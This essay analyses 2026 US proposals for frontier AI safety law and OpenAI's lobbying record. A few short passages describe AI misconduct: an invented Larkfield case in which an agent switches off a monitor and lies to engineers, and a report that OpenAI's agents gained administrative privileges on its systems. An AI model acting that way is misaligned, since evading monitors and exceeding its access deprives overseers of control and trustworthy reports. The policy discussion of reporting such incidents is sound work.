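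OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a "single institutional gatekeeper". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives developers another reason to fear such a gatekeeper.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, accepts that avoiding a government censor is a legitimate aim. Khan thinks publicity and liability would be enough for most of the framework but are weakest for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. I think they are also weak for open-weight models, which nobody can recall if CAISI's warning turns out to be right.

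The deadline could matter even more than the missing veto. Suppose five laboratories each release six models a year, giving CAISI 30 models to evaluate. Suppose also that CAISI has three teams, each working 50 weeks a year and taking six weeks per evaluation. Their combined 150 weeks would allow 25 evaluations, so five models would ship untested.

A fourth team would raise the total to 33, but that would still not guarantee a test for every model. If all five laboratories submitted a model in the same week, four teams could start on only four of them, and the fifth model's evaluation would not finish for 12 weeks. If Congress set a 30-day deadline, no six-week evaluation would finish in time, however many teams CAISI had.

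OpenAI would reduce the workload by exempting some updates to models that CAISI has already tested. If half of the 30 releases were minor updates, three teams would have plenty of time for the other 15. But developers would then have a reason to describe large improvements as minor ones.

Khan points out that this rule binds developers least when CAISI is busiest, and suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. In the example, CAISI finishes an evaluation every two weeks on average, so it would need about ten more weeks for the last five models. That delay seems tolerable once, but without more staff the backlog would grow by another five models each year. An extension works only if Congress also pays for enough evaluators.

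OpenAI's proposed ban on government use would give developers some reason to wait for an evaluation. If a developer released a model because CAISI ran out of time, federal agencies could not use it until it had a recognised evaluation. This would matter to a company with large government contracts, but hardly at all to one that releases its model weights for free.

### Duties that need definitions

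The yearly audit in OpenAI's framework resembles the one in Illinois and would check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also wants outside organisations certified by CAISI to carry out periodic technical assessments. Khan objects that few such organisations exist and that the companies would be paying their own auditors. With only about five frontier laboratories, government staff might do the work sooner and more independently. Khan accepts that private assessors may become useful as the number of models grows. That could happen quickly, since even the five laboratories in the invented example produce 30 releases a year.

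Transparency requirements would be easier to introduce. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and report how they evaluate severe risks and decide on releases. Several companies already do this, so Congress has documents to work from. But developers would write the reports themselves and choose what to redact, and the yearly audit would not check whether the redactions were justified. To address this, Khan proposes that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

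OpenAI also wants to protect employees from retaliation if they report credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures or violations of law. The paper does not define a severe risk. Suppose managers switch off a monitoring system for a weekend, nothing goes wrong, and an engineer reports it to a regulator. The company could argue that this was neither a severe risk nor a safety failure, and the engineer's protection would then depend on a court rejecting that argument. This is one of the easier gaps to close because state whistleblower laws already contain wording that Congress could adapt.

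OpenAI's position on liability needs more work. It says that companies should remain accountable for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors". But if criminals used a model to attack a hospital, would the hospital have to prove that the developer had been careless? Could the developer defend itself by showing that it had passed its audits? Khan notes that OpenAI leaves such questions open, although penalties and lawsuits would give companies a reason to fulfill their other duties.

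The hardest duty to define concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI thinks this may become the most important safety issue of the next decade. It wants developers to share measurements with CAISI, certified assessors to check them, and CAISI to tell policymakers whether safeguards are keeping up. Lehane wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, although AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

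There is no agreed way to measure this. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with help from the companies it would measure. This worries Khan because whoever designs the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. Some industry help is unavoidable, so Khan wants CAISI to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures as starting points, which are the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor them. A rule could build on measures like these, but the first could overstate how much research has sped up. If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code but progress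 is limited by a shortage of good ideas for experiments, research may have sped up much less than that figure suggests.

### Copying the states, then overriding them

OpenAI calls its plan for state law "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states would pass similar laws, Congress would copy the common elements into federal law, and federal law would then preempt state rules on the same frontier safety risks. States could still legislate on other matters, such as protecting children and the electricity supply.

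In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that conflicting state laws would waste money better spent on safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. This argument is weak when applied to the existing frontier laws, because their main duties do not apply to small companies. It is stronger for the largest developers, which could face many different definitions and deadlines under separate state laws. Lehane also argued that states lack access to classified systems and should not make national security decisions for the whole country.

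Khan is most concerned about the order of events, because Congress can override state laws with one sentence but needs years to build a working replacement. Suppose Congress passed OpenAI's plan in March 2027, preempted the states immediately and gave CAISI two years to prepare. The first Illinois audits, due from January 2028, would never happen, and CAISI's evaluations would not begin until March 2029. Some federal duties, such as transparency reports, could start much sooner, but there might be nobody qualified to check them.

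OpenAI wants federal law to preempt state law only once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". That could mean a framework that Congress has enacted or one that is already operating. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent starts operating. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, would continue until federal auditors were ready.

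The boundary of preemption is also unclear. If a state required developers to test chatbots for dangerous advice to teenagers, a company might argue that the requirement was really a frontier safety rule. Khan expects years of litigation unless Congress defines the preempted risks precisely.

### The White House's voluntary review

The executive order on early access to powerful models and OpenAI's paper are both dated 2 June. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers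 may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts the order with OpenAI's proposal for a compulsory system run by civilian scientists at CAISI. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost any civilian body, but it also hacks foreign systems, which gives it some reason to keep a model's discoveries secret. The order is also narrower than OpenAI's proposal, because a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

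Cooperation under the order sounded voluntary but soon became less so. Later in June, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a lawyer asked why any developer would cooperate if it thought the government's tests were inaccurate and still led to such drastic action.

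In July, Lehane made a similar complaint more politely and asked for a consistent, repeatable process. By the time OpenAI was ready to release Astra, the administration had a framework but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra. He said that the review was voluntary but that OpenAI "of course did it," and he called the process productive.

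The Astra review shows that a leading company will submit a very capable model even when the law does not require it. A developer with less to gain from good relations with Washington might refuse. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which tests the government ran or whether they changed anything about the release. OpenAI's June proposal would have required the company to publish the findings and its response, which would have been a clear improvement even if the government could not block the release.

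### The bipartisan draft in Congress

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft would make CAISI permanent and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI would license private auditors to check the largest developers, but the draft would require no government test before release. The auditors would check whether a company follows its safety framework and, going beyond the Illinois law, whether the framework is good enough. The first audit would come within a year of enactment, with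 another every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CAISI could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day violation could cost $90 million, or 18% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to order a company to comply. Auditors, however, would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Immunity might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would remove one reason to be careful, so careful auditing would depend largely on CAISI's willingness to revoke licences.

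The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. The override would expire after three years and is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Even so, the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois most.

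That could leave a gap in incident reporting. The draft counts incidents even if they cause no actual harm, which fixes a serious weakness in the state definitions. But it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developers to get around controls, which the state laws cover. In the invented Larkfield case of March 2027, if the agent switched off the monitor and lied to the engineers, state law might require reports to both California and New York. If the draft had become law and displaced those rules by then, Larkfield might not have to tell any American authority.

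### Anthropic's power to block

Eight days after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic published a proposal that differs from it on the central question. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the plan, says governments should have legal authority to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's full framework (2026) offers several versions of this power. A government agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if an evaluation found a significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on the developer's next models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

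Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could legally release models that CAISI was too busy to evaluate, as with the five models in the earlier example. A developer that released a model without the required evaluation would instead risk a ban on its next model under Anthropic's plan. A government backlog would not be an excuse, because the developer would have to find an evaluator itself.

To prevent abuse of the power to block models, Anthropic also suggests that Congress could require the agency to go to court, or allow it to act only on the listed violations and not on its own view of the risk. The second limit would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company, but would give private evaluators a lot of influence. If a developer could hire the most lenient evaluator, a dangerous model might never trigger the power to block. To address this, Anthropic suggests that the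 government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in important cases.

The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test is a good addition because it could include a rich company that gives its models away. But most of the remedies apply after a release, and banning a developer's next model wouldn't affect weights it has already published.

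Anthropic also set a stricter condition than OpenAI for federal preemption of state law. Congress could override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the specific safety functions that the federal law covers. Under that proposal, complying with federal rules would not protect a company from claims under state law. OpenAI also opposed blanket protection.

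A bill Anthropic was circulating privately in Congress was weaker than its public proposal. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

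Anthropic's options in June already included going to court and leaving evaluators unlicensed. The bigger change is that the leaked bill lets a court act only if the danger is imminent, whereas in June imminent danger was a reason for a court to act faster. A model that could help terrorists prepare an attack over the next year might pose a terrible risk that a judge would not call imminent.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-October. In early September, Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after he testified in 2023, and he blamed the delay on the speed of the technology. A week later, Lehane called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned and said OpenAI expected to support any bill that materially raised safety standards. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be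 reintroduced.

### Limits measured by perplexity

While Congress debated, OpenAI moved towards a limit on AI capability itself, which the April blueprint had not mentioned. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

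Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding.

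To set such limits, laboratories need a common measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model is given part of a sentence and predicts the next three words, one at a time. It assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words that actually follow. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, or 4, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that assigned each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

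Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. In this example, the first model has a loss of 2 bits per word and the second a loss of 1 bit. In practice, models predict pieces of words, and researchers average over a very large amount of text. Prediction tracks ability because some text is hard to predict without understanding it. For instance, a model more or less has to do a calculation to predict its last line reliably.

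Laboratories might agree to stop at a perplexity of 3 on a shared set of texts. A company whose latest model scored 3.2 could continue training better ones. Once it reached 3, it would have to show that it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough before going further. The texts would have to stay secret, as audit questions do.

Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in state law because it also reflects gains from more efficient training methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that could help competitors.

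On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a loss limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

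The first and third drawbacks arise because developers measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Two products could start from the same base model, with the same perplexity, and differ greatly in what they can do. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its products through reinforcement learning. It might also game the measure by saving some of its best training data for that later stage, so that the base model looked weaker than the finished product.

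In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the frontier would otherwise gain ten points in a year, a cap on perplexity might still allow about five. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Developers under a cap would also put more effort into later stages of training, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

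Halving the speed of progress would still give safety researchers more time. But Altman and Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people a model is, and perplexity doesn't measure that. Someone would have to work out which perplexity scores correspond to which abilities, and revise the answer as reinforcement learning improved. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan's objections are a strong reason to include tests of the finished model.

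Downes thinks the November proposal amounts to "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if an independent body decides whether the safeguards are good enough, but fair if each laboratory decides for itself. OpenAI wrote in June that no single company should make decisions about the pace of AI. CAISI would be an obvious judge, but its lack of blocking power would matter more here because a developer could publish CAISI's objections and pass the threshold anyway.

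Laboratories willing to hold back their products may still need help from Congress, because competitors who agree to do so can face antitrust liability. In June, OpenAI asked for legal certainty that companies could collaborate on safety. Khan warned that companies could use such protection to coordinate capability thresholds and releases in ways that weaken competition. The November proposal would require them to coordinate on thresholds, so Congress would have to permit that without also permitting agreements on prices or customers. The proposal also would not bind foreign developers. Axios reported in August that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached frontier-level performance, so a limit that only American companies observed might soon cover only some frontier models.

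## OpenAI's record on laws with similar safeguards

Many critics of the April blueprint liked its ideas more than they trusted its author. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, notes that the blueprint appeared on the same day as a New Yorker investigation that questioned Altman's trustworthiness. She quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought such ambitious ideas would need a lot of political work to come about. Without that work, Leicht wrote, the paper was just public relations "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The worry is that a company can praise a grand plan while opposing the smaller laws that could pass this year.

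Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones, and that its suggestions on audits, incident reports and government use of AI were good. But Calvin also called it cynical, said it did not reflect how OpenAI used its political influence, and challenged the company to "take costly actions to prove me wrong", as Mowshowitz reports. This is a sensible test, because an insincere company could publish the same paper but would be less willing to make sacrifices for its proposals.

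Ecoffet conceded that the ideas were so far only words and that scepticism was reasonable, but replied that the company had to start somewhere. Others wanted to judge the ideas separately from OpenAI. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI had more at stake than anyone, and that this was a reason to bring others into the conversation rather than dismiss the paper. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, thought the ideas were not wrong but had heard all of them in Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. Feliz thought the paper lacked any mechanism for achieving them.

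OpenAI's sincerity matters for predicting whether it will still support these ideas once they are in a bill with deadlines and penalties. It doesn't affect the merits of the ideas, since an audit rule works equally well whoever suggested it. The best evidence of whether the company's support will last is how it treated earlier bills.

### SB 1047 beside the blueprint

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

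| Safeguard | SB 1047 | April blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | A yearly outside audit of compliance, from January 2026 | Standards and a network of auditors first; later, audits of a few high-risk models before and after release |
| Incident reports | Compulsory, to the state attorney general | A system for sharing failures, misuse and near misses with authorities |
| Safety plans | A written protocol before training starts, and the ability to shut the model down | Companies test before release; no written plan among the twenty ideas |
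| Limits on release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not among the twenty ideas |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report violations or unreasonable risks to the state | Not among the twenty ideas |
| Liability | The attorney general can sue | Not among the twenty ideas |

Salvaggio argues that OpenAI was proposing concepts it had helped defeat. That is largely right for audits and incident reports, although SB 1047 would have required compliance audits, while the blueprint's auditors would examine dangerous models. The bill's audits would have begun three months before OpenAI suggested preparing for them in the future.

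SB 1047 would also have required developers to report failures of critical controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. They would have had 72 hours to do so, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had gained administrative privileges on its systems. Under SB 1047, it might have had to tell the attorney general by 7 July, nine days before Hugging Face announced the attack, though it could have argued that no critical harm had become more likely. The vetoed bill was still stricter on this point than OpenAI's June framework, which covered only deployed models.

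The safeguards that the blueprint shares with SB 1047 mostly produce information. The blueprint leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that could stop a release or cost a developer money in court. The June framework addressed whistleblowers and liability, but still did not bar the release of a dangerous model.

SB 1047 also treated open-weight models differently. It would have required developers to consider whether someone could fine-tune a copy into something dangerous, and barred them from publishing the weights if that risk was unreasonable. This addresses Altman's main worry before release, while developers can still act on it, whereas a containment playbook starts afterwards. Developers might have published far fewer open models as a result, since nobody can foresee every use of a copy.

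The blueprint is broader in other respects. It calls for limits on governments and for an international network, which a state could hardly have provided. Salvaggio also compares the blueprint's "right to AI" with CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 would have planned for researchers and start-ups.

### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2024

In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that CBRN risks are a national security matter and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand them. Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

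The argument about expertise is good, at least for nuclear weapons. The argument about people leaving is weaker. SB 1047 defined developers by the models they trained, not by where their offices were, so moving to Texas would not obviously have helped a company avoid the law.

The larger problem was the federal alternative Kwon pointed to, which consisted of President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary commitments and bills in Congress, one of which OpenAI had endorsed. President Trump revoked the order five months later. By mid-October 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier safety, so a state that took OpenAI's advice would have waited more than two years without getting federal rules.

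Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board, but did not argue that audits or incident reports were bad ideas. Salvaggio offers a "sympathetic reading" in which OpenAI disliked the venue or the details more than the goals. The letter fits this reading on venue, but contains almost nothing about the details. OpenAI also lobbied Newsom for the veto, according to Salvaggio.

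### Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

OpenAI's opposition does not seem limited to state rules. Salvaggio says it also tried to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act that would have increased oversight of companies making high-risk systems. Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, makes a similar case in Tech Policy Press, citing an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The investigation found that OpenAI and four larger technology companies had shaped the EU's code of practice and weakened its obligations on copyright and discrimination. Altman also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but withdrew the threat within days.

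This shows that OpenAI also lobbied against strict rules outside the United States. It is weaker evidence about the blueprint's safeguards, because copyright and discrimination are different subjects and the investigation covered five companies together. OpenAI later signed the code.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending in California, OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. OpenAI had done both, so it would have met California's requirements automatically. The EU code at least involved real duties, but the federal option would have let developers satisfy state law through a voluntary testing agreement.

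According to Goldman, Calvin accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 and of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode. Calvin is a party to the dispute, but his accusations explain why he wanted more than a paper from OpenAI.

OpenAI responded more warmly to New York's RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to make it more like California's law. Lehane called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction", Global Relay reported, though he still preferred a single national standard. The news site Transformer blamed industry opposition for the loss of the law's audit requirement but did not name OpenAI, so the company's role is unclear.

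### The Illinois liability shield

Less than two weeks after OpenAI published the blueprint, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that the company was backing Illinois bill SB 3444. The bill would exempt a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did more than $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. The exemption would also cover disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety plan, which nobody would enforce.

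Under the bill, a developer could still have faced claims if its carelessness contributed to 50 deaths, but not if it contributed to 5,000. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill and supported a different one, which became SB 315.

In May, OpenAI reversed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Transformer report on testimony by OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it would help harmonise state and national standards, and that the company had been "silent" on liability. This explanation is hard to accept because the shield was the bill's central provision, according to PPC Land, and an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that the company supported the bill's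 approach.

In 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which requires audits, although it had opposed a state audit requirement in 2024, so its preference for federal rules was evidently not absolute. It may have lost patience with Congress, and it may also have decided to accept audits of its own safety framework in exchange for uniform state laws.

### Whose money is in Leading the Future

Much of the distrust concerns Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). According to Fortune (2025), its backers launched it in August 2025 with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians from both parties and oppose those they thought were holding the industry back.

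By the end of March 2026 the super PAC had raised $75.5 million, nearly all of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI is not among the top donors. On 1 June, the company wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. Its rival Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety.

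Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, as naming OpenAI among four entities that funded the project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave money. Leamer may have meant Brockman, who donated to the super PAC that pays for the nonprofit. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check who funded it.

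OpenAI's influence over the fund is harder to rule out than a financial contribution. Lehane advised on setting up the fund. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked one of the fund's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the fund denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane is no longer involved.

The fund's most prominent target was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and a rival network with donors from Anthropic together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores lost, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported. OpenAI had welcomed the law, but a fund co-financed by its president then spent millions against Bores. Even if OpenAI had no say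 in this, a politician deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill might well have concluded that doing so would attract similar opposition.

### Costly actions since May

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is probably the best evidence in its favour. The bill subjects the company to yearly audits, and endorsing it put OpenAI at odds with one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, which backed a group that opposed the bill. Giving up the liability shield was a smaller concession, because experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

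The politics of Leading the Future also changed, largely because of OpenAI's staff. Employees pressed Lehane about the fund at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer, and the company issued its public statement shortly afterwards. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June he had no plans to give more, although the fund had announced a second $25 million from the couple. The reason he gave was that the fund had become a distraction for people at OpenAI, not that he disagreed with its aims. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC that wants stronger regulation. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given to Leading the Future.

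Leading the Future became friendlier to state laws and endorsed the RAISE Act. Build American AI supported the Illinois bill too, but Gizmodo reports that it criticised the audit requirement. Transformer notes that the fund's shift matched OpenAI's. OpenAI may have influenced the fund, or the fund may have stopped fighting laws that were going to pass.

On 9 September, Lehane endorsed four more California bills. Two concern independent assessors and auditors of AI, and one would protect young people who use chatbots. The fourth, AB 1864, would make companies that synthesise DNA follow federal screening standards, a requirement that OpenAI's biodefence plan had not asked governments to impose. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

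All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsements came too late to affect the votes, but they could still influence the governor's decision to sign. He had vetoed SB 1047, which had also passed the legislature, after OpenAI lobbied against it. This time OpenAI was telling him that it supported the bills.

Mowshowitz set a harder standard than Calvin. He would believe OpenAI if it spent large amounts of money and political capital on these ideas, even if that risked antagonising people such as David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House. OpenAI's call for compulsory federal testing did go further than the White House wanted. But when Lehane promised in September to support stronger federal legislation, he did not name a bill, and a general promise takes much less money and political capital than campaigning for a specific bill that some of one's allies oppose.

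OpenAI offered little money by comparison for developing the blueprint. The Brockmans' $25 million would have paid for 250 of OpenAI's research grants at the maximum of $100,000 in cash. In its June update on the more than 400 responses, OpenAI named no grant recipients and did not say what the respondents had proposed or whether it would answer them. It could easily have shown that it was taking the responses seriously by publishing the main suggestions with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

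Supporting regulation also became politically easier during the year. Sledge reports that public anger over data centres and jobs made AI super PACs wary, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost. OpenAI's endorsements would be much the same whether it changed its mind because its models became more dangerous, as Lehane says, or because opposing safety laws had become unpopular with voters and its own staff.

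Nemitz wanted OpenAI to start by reversing its opposition to binding safety laws, and by September it had mostly done so. He also suspected that the company wanted rules only large firms could manage. That motive could explain a preference for rules OpenAI helps to write, but not its opposition to SB 1047, which would have applied only to very expensive models. SB 1047 would also have forbidden developers to release models that were too dangerous. None of the three state laws on frontier models that OpenAI now supports includes such a ban, and the company has not yet backed a bill that does.
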